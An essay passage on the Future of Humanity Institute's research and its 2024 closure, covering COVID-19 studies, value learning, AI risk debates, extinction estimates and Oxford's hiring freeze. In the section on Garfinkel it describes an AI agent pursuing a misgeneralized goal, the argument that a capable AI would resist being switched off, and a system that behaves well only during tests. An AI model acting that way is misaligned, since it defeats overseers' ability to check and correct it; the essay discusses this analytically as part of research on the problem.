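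Banholzer and colleagues' model generally produced smaller estimates but a similar ranking of the measures. Their more serious criticism came from applying Brauner and colleagues' model to their own data on 20 Western countries, which used somewhat different definitions. The estimated effect of closing schools was then only 7 per cent. This figure is not quite comparable with Brauner and colleagues' larger one, because it refers to primary schools and theirs includes universities. But Banholzer and colleagues concluded that the choice of countries and definitions mattered more than the details of the model. Brauner and colleagues had tested their results under 206 alternative conditions, which varied the model, its parameters and the countries included but kept their own definitions of the measures.

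The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, and neither should be applied to later waves. In *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) found that closures and bans on gatherings reduced transmission less in Europe's second wave than in the first, probably because people had already made schools and other places safer.

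FHI deserves only part of the credit for the 2020 study. The paper lists it among 19 affiliations, the first of which is a machine learning group in Oxford's computer science department. On its home page, FHI described Jan Brauner, the lead author, as one of its doctoral scholars and Mrinank Sharma as an affiliate. Kulveit, the last author, worked at FHI. Sandberg lists the study among the biosecurity team's contributions, but Lewis, Nelson, Millett and Snyder-Beattie are not among its authors. He also calls it one of the ten most referenced papers in the history of *Science*, whereas FHI claimed on its home page that it had the journal's seventh-highest Altmetric score, a measure of online attention.

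### Learning what people want

The technical AI safety team worked closely with DeepMind and held monthly seminars with it. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Stuart Armstrong worked on topics including oracles (systems that only answer questions), AI designed to have little impact on the world, ways to interrupt a system safely, and value learning, in which a machine infers what people want. Owain Evans led work on learning from human preferences and supervision. Ryan Carey, a former doctor, studied how to align advanced machine learning systems with human values, according to CSER's *Ryan Carey*. Chris van Merwijk joined from the scholars programme.

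Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, later one of the COVID-19 researchers, found a basic obstacle to value learning. Their paper, *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, appears in the *December 2018 newsletter* of MIRI, an AI safety group in California. Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well, and an observer cannot tell which from the moves alone. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not help, because absurd explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one. One absurd explanation is that people are perfectly rational and want exactly what they end up doing. A designer must therefore add assumptions about how people fall short of their goals, which no amount of observed behaviour can supply.

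Evans's approach was more experimental. In *Trial without Error* (2017), he and three colleagues asked how a system could learn by trial and error without making a single disastrous mistake. A person watched software learn to play Atari games and blocked any move that would cause what the researchers defined as a catastrophe. After about four hours, a second program that had learned to imitate the person took over. It prevented every catastrophe when the definition was simple, but only reduced the number when the definition was more complex. The team calculated that harder environments would need an impractical amount of human labour. Evans later worked with research scholars on a test of whether language models answer truthfully. Ough says major developers still use the test.

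### Superintelligence as a set of services

Researchers in both lines of work mostly imagined AI as an agent, a system that pursues goals by acting on the world. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that companies develop AI to do particular jobs, such as translating a document or designing a component, each with a defined output and limited time and computing power, and that the system needs no goals beyond finishing the job.

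Drexler extended this to the most ambitious uses of AI. Research on AI also consists of many separate jobs, so automating them could speed up progress without any single system rewriting itself. If one of the resulting services could develop new services on request, the whole collection could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could do, and no component would need long-term goals of its own. People could ask several services for competing plans and use others to look for faults, which would be safer than trusting one agent. Drexler claimed that people could gain most of the benefits without agents, not that nobody would build them.

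Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition will favour AI agents even if tool AIs are safer, because a system that can act and gather its own information will outperform one that only advises.

By late 2026 the evidence supported Branwen's view of what people would want from AI, and part of Drexler's view of how they would get it. The strongest models worked as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Customers evidently wanted to give the system a goal and let it choose the steps. But the agents usually worked on assigned tasks, and developers sped up AI research much as Drexler had described, by using AI to automate more and more of the work. Sandberg's judgement that Drexler's report anticipated many later developments is fair in this respect.

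The safety argument has held up less well. Drexler expected many specialised services, whereas a few general models now do most kinds of work. If the agent that writes a plan and the agent that checks it are copies of the same model, they may share blind spots. A time limit also does little to restrict an agent while it is running, and an agent can do a lot of damage in a day.

### A critic from inside FHI

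In a 2020 interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, Ben Garfinkel of GovAI criticized the classic arguments for AI risk, chiefly the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, so a machine with slightly wrong goals could become extremely dangerous.

Garfinkel thought that the argument often assumed a sudden jump from modest AI to something far beyond human control. If progress is gradual, people will meet weaker versions of the problem first and have time to respond. He also objected to the assumption that engineers would build a system's intelligence first and add its goals afterwards, because in practice the two develop together. A cleaning robot that smashed the furniture would not count as a capable cleaner, and its makers would have to correct its behaviour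 before they could sell it. Finally, he argued that developers do not choose goals at random, so disaster could be unlikely even if most possible goals would lead to it.

The best reply is that, even if progress is gradual, developers reward behaviour and cannot directly see the goal that produces it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully past obstacles to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin. Its abilities had carried over to the new situation but the intended goal had not, and its performance in training had given no sign of this.

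The coin experiment answers Garfinkel's point about abilities and goals better than his point about time. It shows that a system can pass its tests with the wrong goal, but in this case the researchers noticed as soon as they moved the coin. The danger is greater if a capable system recognises tests and behaves well only during them, or if competition leads companies to deploy systems before anyone has checked their goals. Garfinkel did not conclude that the risk was negligible, and he still wanted more people to work on it. But he thought the arguments had received too little scrutiny given how many careers and how much money depended on them.

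### How likely is natural extinction?

Bostrom, Sandberg and Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, did much of the work in macrostrategy. Sandberg describes much of this research as a search for crucial considerations, which are facts or arguments that would radically change which actions seem worthwhile. One candidate was whether the main threats to humanity come from nature or from people.

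Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall addressed this in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). Instead of adding up asteroids, volcanoes and other known dangers, they started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction in any year is *p*, and does not change, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − *p*)^200,000. They then asked how large *p* could be before survival became surprising. Taking a 10 per cent chance of survival as the threshold gives:

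(1 − *p*)^200,000 = 0.1

*p* = 1 − 0.1^(1/200,000) ≈ 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000

If the risk were any higher, humans would have had less than a 10 per cent chance of surviving until now. The probability that the true risk is lower also depends on what one believed beforehand, so it is not necessarily 90 per cent. A much stricter threshold, a one-in-a-million chance of survival, raises the bound to about 1 in 14,000 per year. Keeping the 10 per cent threshold but using the roughly two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed lowers the bound to about 1 in 870,000.

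The calculation has an apparent flaw, because anybody who looks back will find that their own species has survived, however dangerous its past was. FHI researchers had raised this kind of problem themselves. In 2010 Sandberg, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković called it the "anthropic shadow", a bias that can hide past dangers from the survivors.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall replied that any observer's species must have survived so far, but not necessarily for 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000, most species able to ask about that risk would probably do so when they were tens of thousands of years old, because few would last longer. The bias would be severe only if intelligent observers were very unlikely to appear until a species was very old. The researchers modelled several ways the appearance of observers might depend on a species' age and concluded that the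 bias probably made little difference. Their bounds also fit the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans of other human species, which we could study whether or not they had survived.

A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 1 in 870 per century. The same method cannot rule out even very high risks from technology, because humanity's record with its most powerful inventions is too short. By 2020 people had lived with nuclear weapons for 75 years, and solving (1 − *p*)^75 = 0.1 gives a yearly limit of about 3 per cent.

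### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares research to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). None has been black, which would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from everyday materials. This turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody knew that in advance.

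His argument has four steps:

1. People keep inventing things, and they cannot reliably undo an invention once it exists.
2. Some possible technology may make mass destruction easy, or give powerful states a strong incentive to cause it.
3. If research continues, somebody will eventually find that technology.
4. The world is in what Bostrom calls a "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably stop states from harming each other, and among billions of people at least a few would use a destructive technology whatever it cost them.

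It follows that civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it leaves the default condition first. Bostrom presents this as a hypothesis. The second step is the weakest, because the absence of a black ball so far does not show whether one exists.

If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, slowing down particular technologies would help, but a worldwide ban on research seems neither feasible nor desirable, and changing everybody's motives would be even harder. Bostrom therefore considers two drastic remedies, much stronger global governance and preventive policing. He imagines a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, while software and officials watch for signs of a forbidden project.

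The main objection is that a world government that could see everything might become a tyranny nobody could overthrow, which would itself be an existential catastrophe and is one of the four routes to disaster in Dafoe's research agenda. The surveillance would also do certain harm to guard against a black ball that may never appear. Bostrom acknowledges the danger and does not recommend building the system now. He suggests that a society might prepare the means of control and use them only if a black ball appears. This is not very reassuring, because a government could use them for other reasons. Surveillance of individuals would also do nothing about the version of the problem in which governments have the incentive to attack.

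### Ord's one in six

Ord estimated the probability of all these dangers in *The Precipice*, a book for general readers published in March 2020, just before Britain's first lockdown. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 6.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| All natural risks, not counting pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
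| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other foreseen risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

The estimates for natural risks draw on the fossil record and on the known frequency of asteroid impacts and eruptions. The others are judgements. For AI, Ord told 80,000 Hours that he saw about a 50 per cent chance that something more intelligent than humanity would be created within the century, which is in line with expert surveys. He put the chance that humans would then lose control of their future at 20 per cent, which makes the overall risk 10 per cent. The estimates already allow for people taking the risks more seriously as the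 risks grow.

Critics have focused on how little evidence supports the largest estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad, in a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*, objected that Ord offered too little evidence for figures such as 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Ord warned readers that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If all were wrong in the same direction, the total could be anywhere from about 1 in 16 to nearly 1 in 2. Expert surveys support only one of the two figures in his AI calculation, and the other, 20 per cent, is his own estimate.

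Other forecasters have given much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on short-term questions) gave human extinction by 2100 a 1 per cent chance, while the median expert on the risks gave it 6 per cent. Ord's total should be somewhat higher because it also covers catastrophes that leave survivors, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The superforecasters are not a reliable standard either, since they gave only about a 2 per cent chance to AI's 2025 success at the Mathematical Olympiad. Ord's ranking of human technology as a far greater risk than nature has much better support than his total, because the bound on natural extinction does not depend on intuition about AI.

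## The hiring and fundraising freeze from 2020

When Ord published *The Precipice* in March 2020, FHI had around 40 staff and was planning another intake of research scholars. Within a year it could no longer recruit. Former staff say Oxford had stopped its hiring and fundraising, and FHI shrank from then until it closed.

### When hiring stopped

Sandberg writes that the Faculty imposed the freeze "starting in 2020". The closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website used the same sentence, so the two are effectively one source. Ough (2025), in the chapter *The Misfit Prodigy*, dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and reports that it came as a shock at FHI. One former employee placed it in early 2021, because the scholars programme tried to recruit another cohort that January and could not.

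These dates are compatible. The same employee received a job offer in late 2020 and started in October 2021, so newcomers were still arriving months after the decision. Some staff probably noticed the freeze only when the next recruitment round failed. It is unclear how many of the eight or so scholars' posts advertised for spring 2021 had been filled by then.

According to Ough, the freeze was occasionally lifted briefly when FHI negotiated an exception, though he does not say for which posts. Neither Ough nor Sandberg explains whether the fundraising freeze covered only new applications or also renewals and gifts already under discussion. They also differ on who was responsible, with Sandberg naming the Faculty and Ough the university. Oxford has not clarified this. When Ough sent it detailed questions, it replied with the statement it had already issued about the closure.

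### Grants that FHI could not fully use

Open Philanthropy made two more grants in 2021, which seems odd if FHI could not raise funds. It gave about $3.1 million through the university for the scholars programme, and $400,000 through an outside charity for administration.

The larger grant may have been a negotiated exception, or the parties may have agreed on it before the ban. Either way, it did not restart the scholars programme, because FHI still could not hire. The former employee wrote that the programme had not been able to bring in anyone new since Open Philanthropy recommended the grant in April 2021. The smaller grant is easier to reconcile with the freeze, since an outside charity could presumably pay for administrative help that FHI could not hire through the Faculty.

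Sandberg says much of the 2018 grant went unspent because the Faculty had limited capacity to process appointments and because hiring freezes followed. The Faculty's limited capacity suggests that FHI was already behind with its hiring before 2020. Because part of the grant depended on filling posts, the freeze also cut off income that the funder had been willing to provide. Sandberg does not say how much was left, and Open Philanthropy's grant page lists only the amount committed.

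### Friction before the freeze

FHI's staff had complained about Oxford's procedures for years. In the best-known case, FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails before they could use one small grant. At five minutes an email, that is about 26 hours of work. One administrator proposed "the Oxford" as a unit of effort equal to 308 emails. Some of the emails may have dealt with FHI's own mistakes, so the number does not show who was at fault.

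Appointments were a more serious problem. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI lost a new hire because the Faculty had moved so slowly. Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. He adds that the preference for conventional academic careers sometimes prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. The 2018 grant was largely for biosecurity and AI governance, so FHI had promised to grow in the subjects where a philosophy faculty was least able to help it recruit.

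The university found a grant for Jan Kulveit's COVID-19 project too difficult to accept, partly because the project would have used the money to hire outside software engineers. The grant would have paid for medium-range forecasts and warnings of a possible second wave. Kulveit told Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and that he began to worry about the other risks FHI studied. FHI staff believed that such delays cost lives. This is plausible, but it depends on whether governments would have acted on better forecasts.

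Several former staff told Ough that relations with the Faculty got worse in 2018, when it had a new chair. That was also the year of the large grant and the first scholars, so the change of chair is not the only possible reason. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were accumulating.

In 2019 FHI staff used a shared document to list threats to the institute's existence. Many suggested some kind of administrative trouble, and someone specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. Another suggestion was that too much of FHI's research ended up in private documents and had little wider effect. Ough's informant noted that this seems to have happened to the 2019 document too.

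### Hostility or mismanagement?

Bostrom blames the Faculty. In a statement that the Oxford Times quoted, he described "a pressure to conform" followed by "a death by bureaucracy", and pointed out that most of FHI's researchers were by then not philosophers. He told Ough that the Faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later, whereas FHI needed to change direction quickly. Sandberg similarly writes of "gradual suffocation" by rigid rules and slow decisions.

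Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought the Faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. This difference may explain why the Faculty's philosophers were not impressed by FHI, but it was not new in 2020, so it cannot by itself explain why hiring stopped that year.

Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed that Oxford had designed the freeze to stifle FHI's work. They had experienced its effects but had not made the decision to impose it. Ough also quotes an academic from another department who had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for" FHI, but a low opinion of the institute does not amount to a plan to destroy it.

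Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run FHI for four years from 2011, puts more of the blame on the institute. In a passage that Ough quotes, he wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh started meeting the administrator once a month and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted, sometimes by following a procedure it had been ignoring. Ignoring these procedures had added to the administrator's workload. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

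Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted that Bostrom's handling of the Faculty would turn out to be the biggest single cause of FHI's closure, although he thought Oxford had also behaved very badly at times. He had left years before the freeze, and another former member of the operations staff divided the blame differently. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's story shows that ordinary courtesy overcame some of the obstacles.

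Minor offences continued to annoy the university. It told staff off for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. According to Ough, FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly charges.

FHI also tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to make the case for greater autonomy to the university's vice-chancellor. Staff told Ough that this was not well received.

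Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the scholars programme, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some of FHI's allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who was reluctant to spend time communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university, and that this had harmed FHI. His criticism deserves particular weight because he had seen the freeze stop his own programme, and because he still thought in 2024 that Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI".

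The letter came too late to have caused the freeze, but it may have prolonged it. Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed it to the Faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

Sandberg accepts part of this criticism. He writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times seriously misjudged how people elsewhere in Oxford would take its messages. He adds that it kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. He blames the Faculty for FHI's decline, so these admissions are more persuasive than they would be from a critic of FHI.

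### Oxford's pandemic rules

Oxford restricted recruitment across the whole university in 2020. According to BBC News' *Coronavirus*, the vice-chancellor announced the measures in an email to staff because of financial uncertainty caused by the pandemic. The University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020) took effect on 21 April for an initial 12 months. Its main purpose was to control salaries that Oxford paid from its own funds, so its rules were more lenient for some posts funded by outside grants.

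| Type of post | Wholly paid for by outside grants | Paid for wholly or partly by Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| Research, grades 1 to 10 | Exempt; the department decided | Division or central panel had to approve |
| Professional, administrative and support | Division or central panel had to approve | Division or central panel had to approve |
| Most senior research and administrative grades | Central panel had to approve | Central panel had to approve |

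FHI paid for most of its growth with outside grants, so the rules should not have stopped it from hiring ordinary researchers or scholars. The rules were less clear about administrators. The table follows the summary at the end of the protocol, but an earlier paragraph exempts all wholly externally funded posts in grades 1 to 10, not only research posts. If the summary applied, FHI could cite its outside funding in support of a new administrative post, but it also had to make a strong case that existing staff elsewhere in the division could not absorb the work. That requirement could have made FHI's shortage of administrators worse.

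The pandemic is otherwise a poor explanation. Oxford's rules came into force months before FHI's hiring stopped, and they did not restrict fundraising. A university short of money would be unlikely to discourage fundraising. FHI was also still under its own freeze in June 2022, more than a year after the initial 12 months had ended.

### The Global Priorities Institute as a comparison

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, was in the same Faculty as FHI. The two shared some funders and, after FHI moved in 2021, a building. The former FHI employee recalled that GPI was still recruiting long after FHI had stopped. Some people suspected that GPI avoided the Faculty by hiring through an outside foundation, but the employee believed that most or all of its staff worked for the university.

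The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) did research that overlapped with FHI's. Its website lists publications on human extinction, AI takeover and the moral status of digital minds. The Faculty evidently did not object in principle to such subjects or to philanthropic funding for them. But GPI's researchers published much of this work in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and Ough calls GPI "less zany than FHI and more academically legible".

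This counts against the idea that the Faculty was simply hostile to research on humanity's future. It does not show whether GPI did better because its work was more conventional or because it managed its relations with the Faculty more carefully.

Ough cited the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as an organisation that had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, but GPI closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI. Its closure notice gives no reason. GPI's ability to hire when FHI could not still needs explaining, but GPI is no longer an example of how such an institute could last at Oxford.

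### Too big for the Faculty

The remaining explanation is that FHI had grown too large for the Faculty to administer. Its employment policy added to the work. Sandberg explains that because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, FHI gave people contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 per cent of them. If all 40 staff had such contracts, between 13 and 20 would expire in an average year, and each would require an extension or a new appointment. An institute of four people would have had one or two. The larger FHI also had more grants, students and visitors to look after.

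Bostrom told Ough that Oxford gave him a similar explanation, saying it did not have the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him. In a personal essay about the closure, Sandberg compared Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had grown too big for its hole.

Size explains more of the evidence than the other explanations. It fits the growing trouble after 2018 and FHI's failure to spend its largest grant. It could also explain why the Faculty would limit fundraising as well as hiring, since each new grant brought more paperwork. But FHI had funders willing to pay for administrators, so a shortage of capacity alone should not have lasted more than three years. FHI and the Faculty probably did not agree on a remedy because relations between them were bad.

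Oxford did not mention the freeze in its public statement. The university told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It acknowledged the institute's "important contribution" and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. It did not say what was wrong with FHI's structure or why a different one would not have worked. The former employee recalled a formal Faculty review of FHI in early 2022 but never heard the result.

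FHI's senior staff had considered several other structures. Bostrom could have continued to direct the research while a chief executive took over management, or FHI could have joined one of Oxford's colleges. The staff also held talks about moving to the Faculty of Physics. Ough reports that they suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging that plan, but offers no evidence. They also considered leaving Oxford, but they valued their connection with the university.

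### From 40 staff to closure

FHI's short contracts, which had given it flexibility while it could hire, made it shrink once it could not. At the usual rate of extension, an institute of 40 would have had about 12 people left after two or three years, even if nobody resigned. Some researchers also left early for other jobs. The former employee went part-time and then resigned, partly because another organisation had a more coherent strategy and FHI offered little management or support.

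The largest single loss was GovAI, which left the university in 2021. Sandberg writes that it left to escape restrictions the Faculty's administration had imposed. GovAI had nine full-time researchers in 2020, so its departure probably accounts for a considerable part of the fall in FHI's numbers. GovAI has continued its work independently, and Ough credited it in 2025 with helping to shape how society manages the development of AI.

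Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left FHI in June 2022. By then, according to Ough, FHI had as many staff as when Singh arrived in 2017. The Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. Also in 2022, Sandberg recalls, FHI lost the ability to update its own website.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had disparaged the intelligence of black people. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, but he told Ough that the university later said the affair had played no part in its decision to close FHI.

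Late in 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff. In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024.
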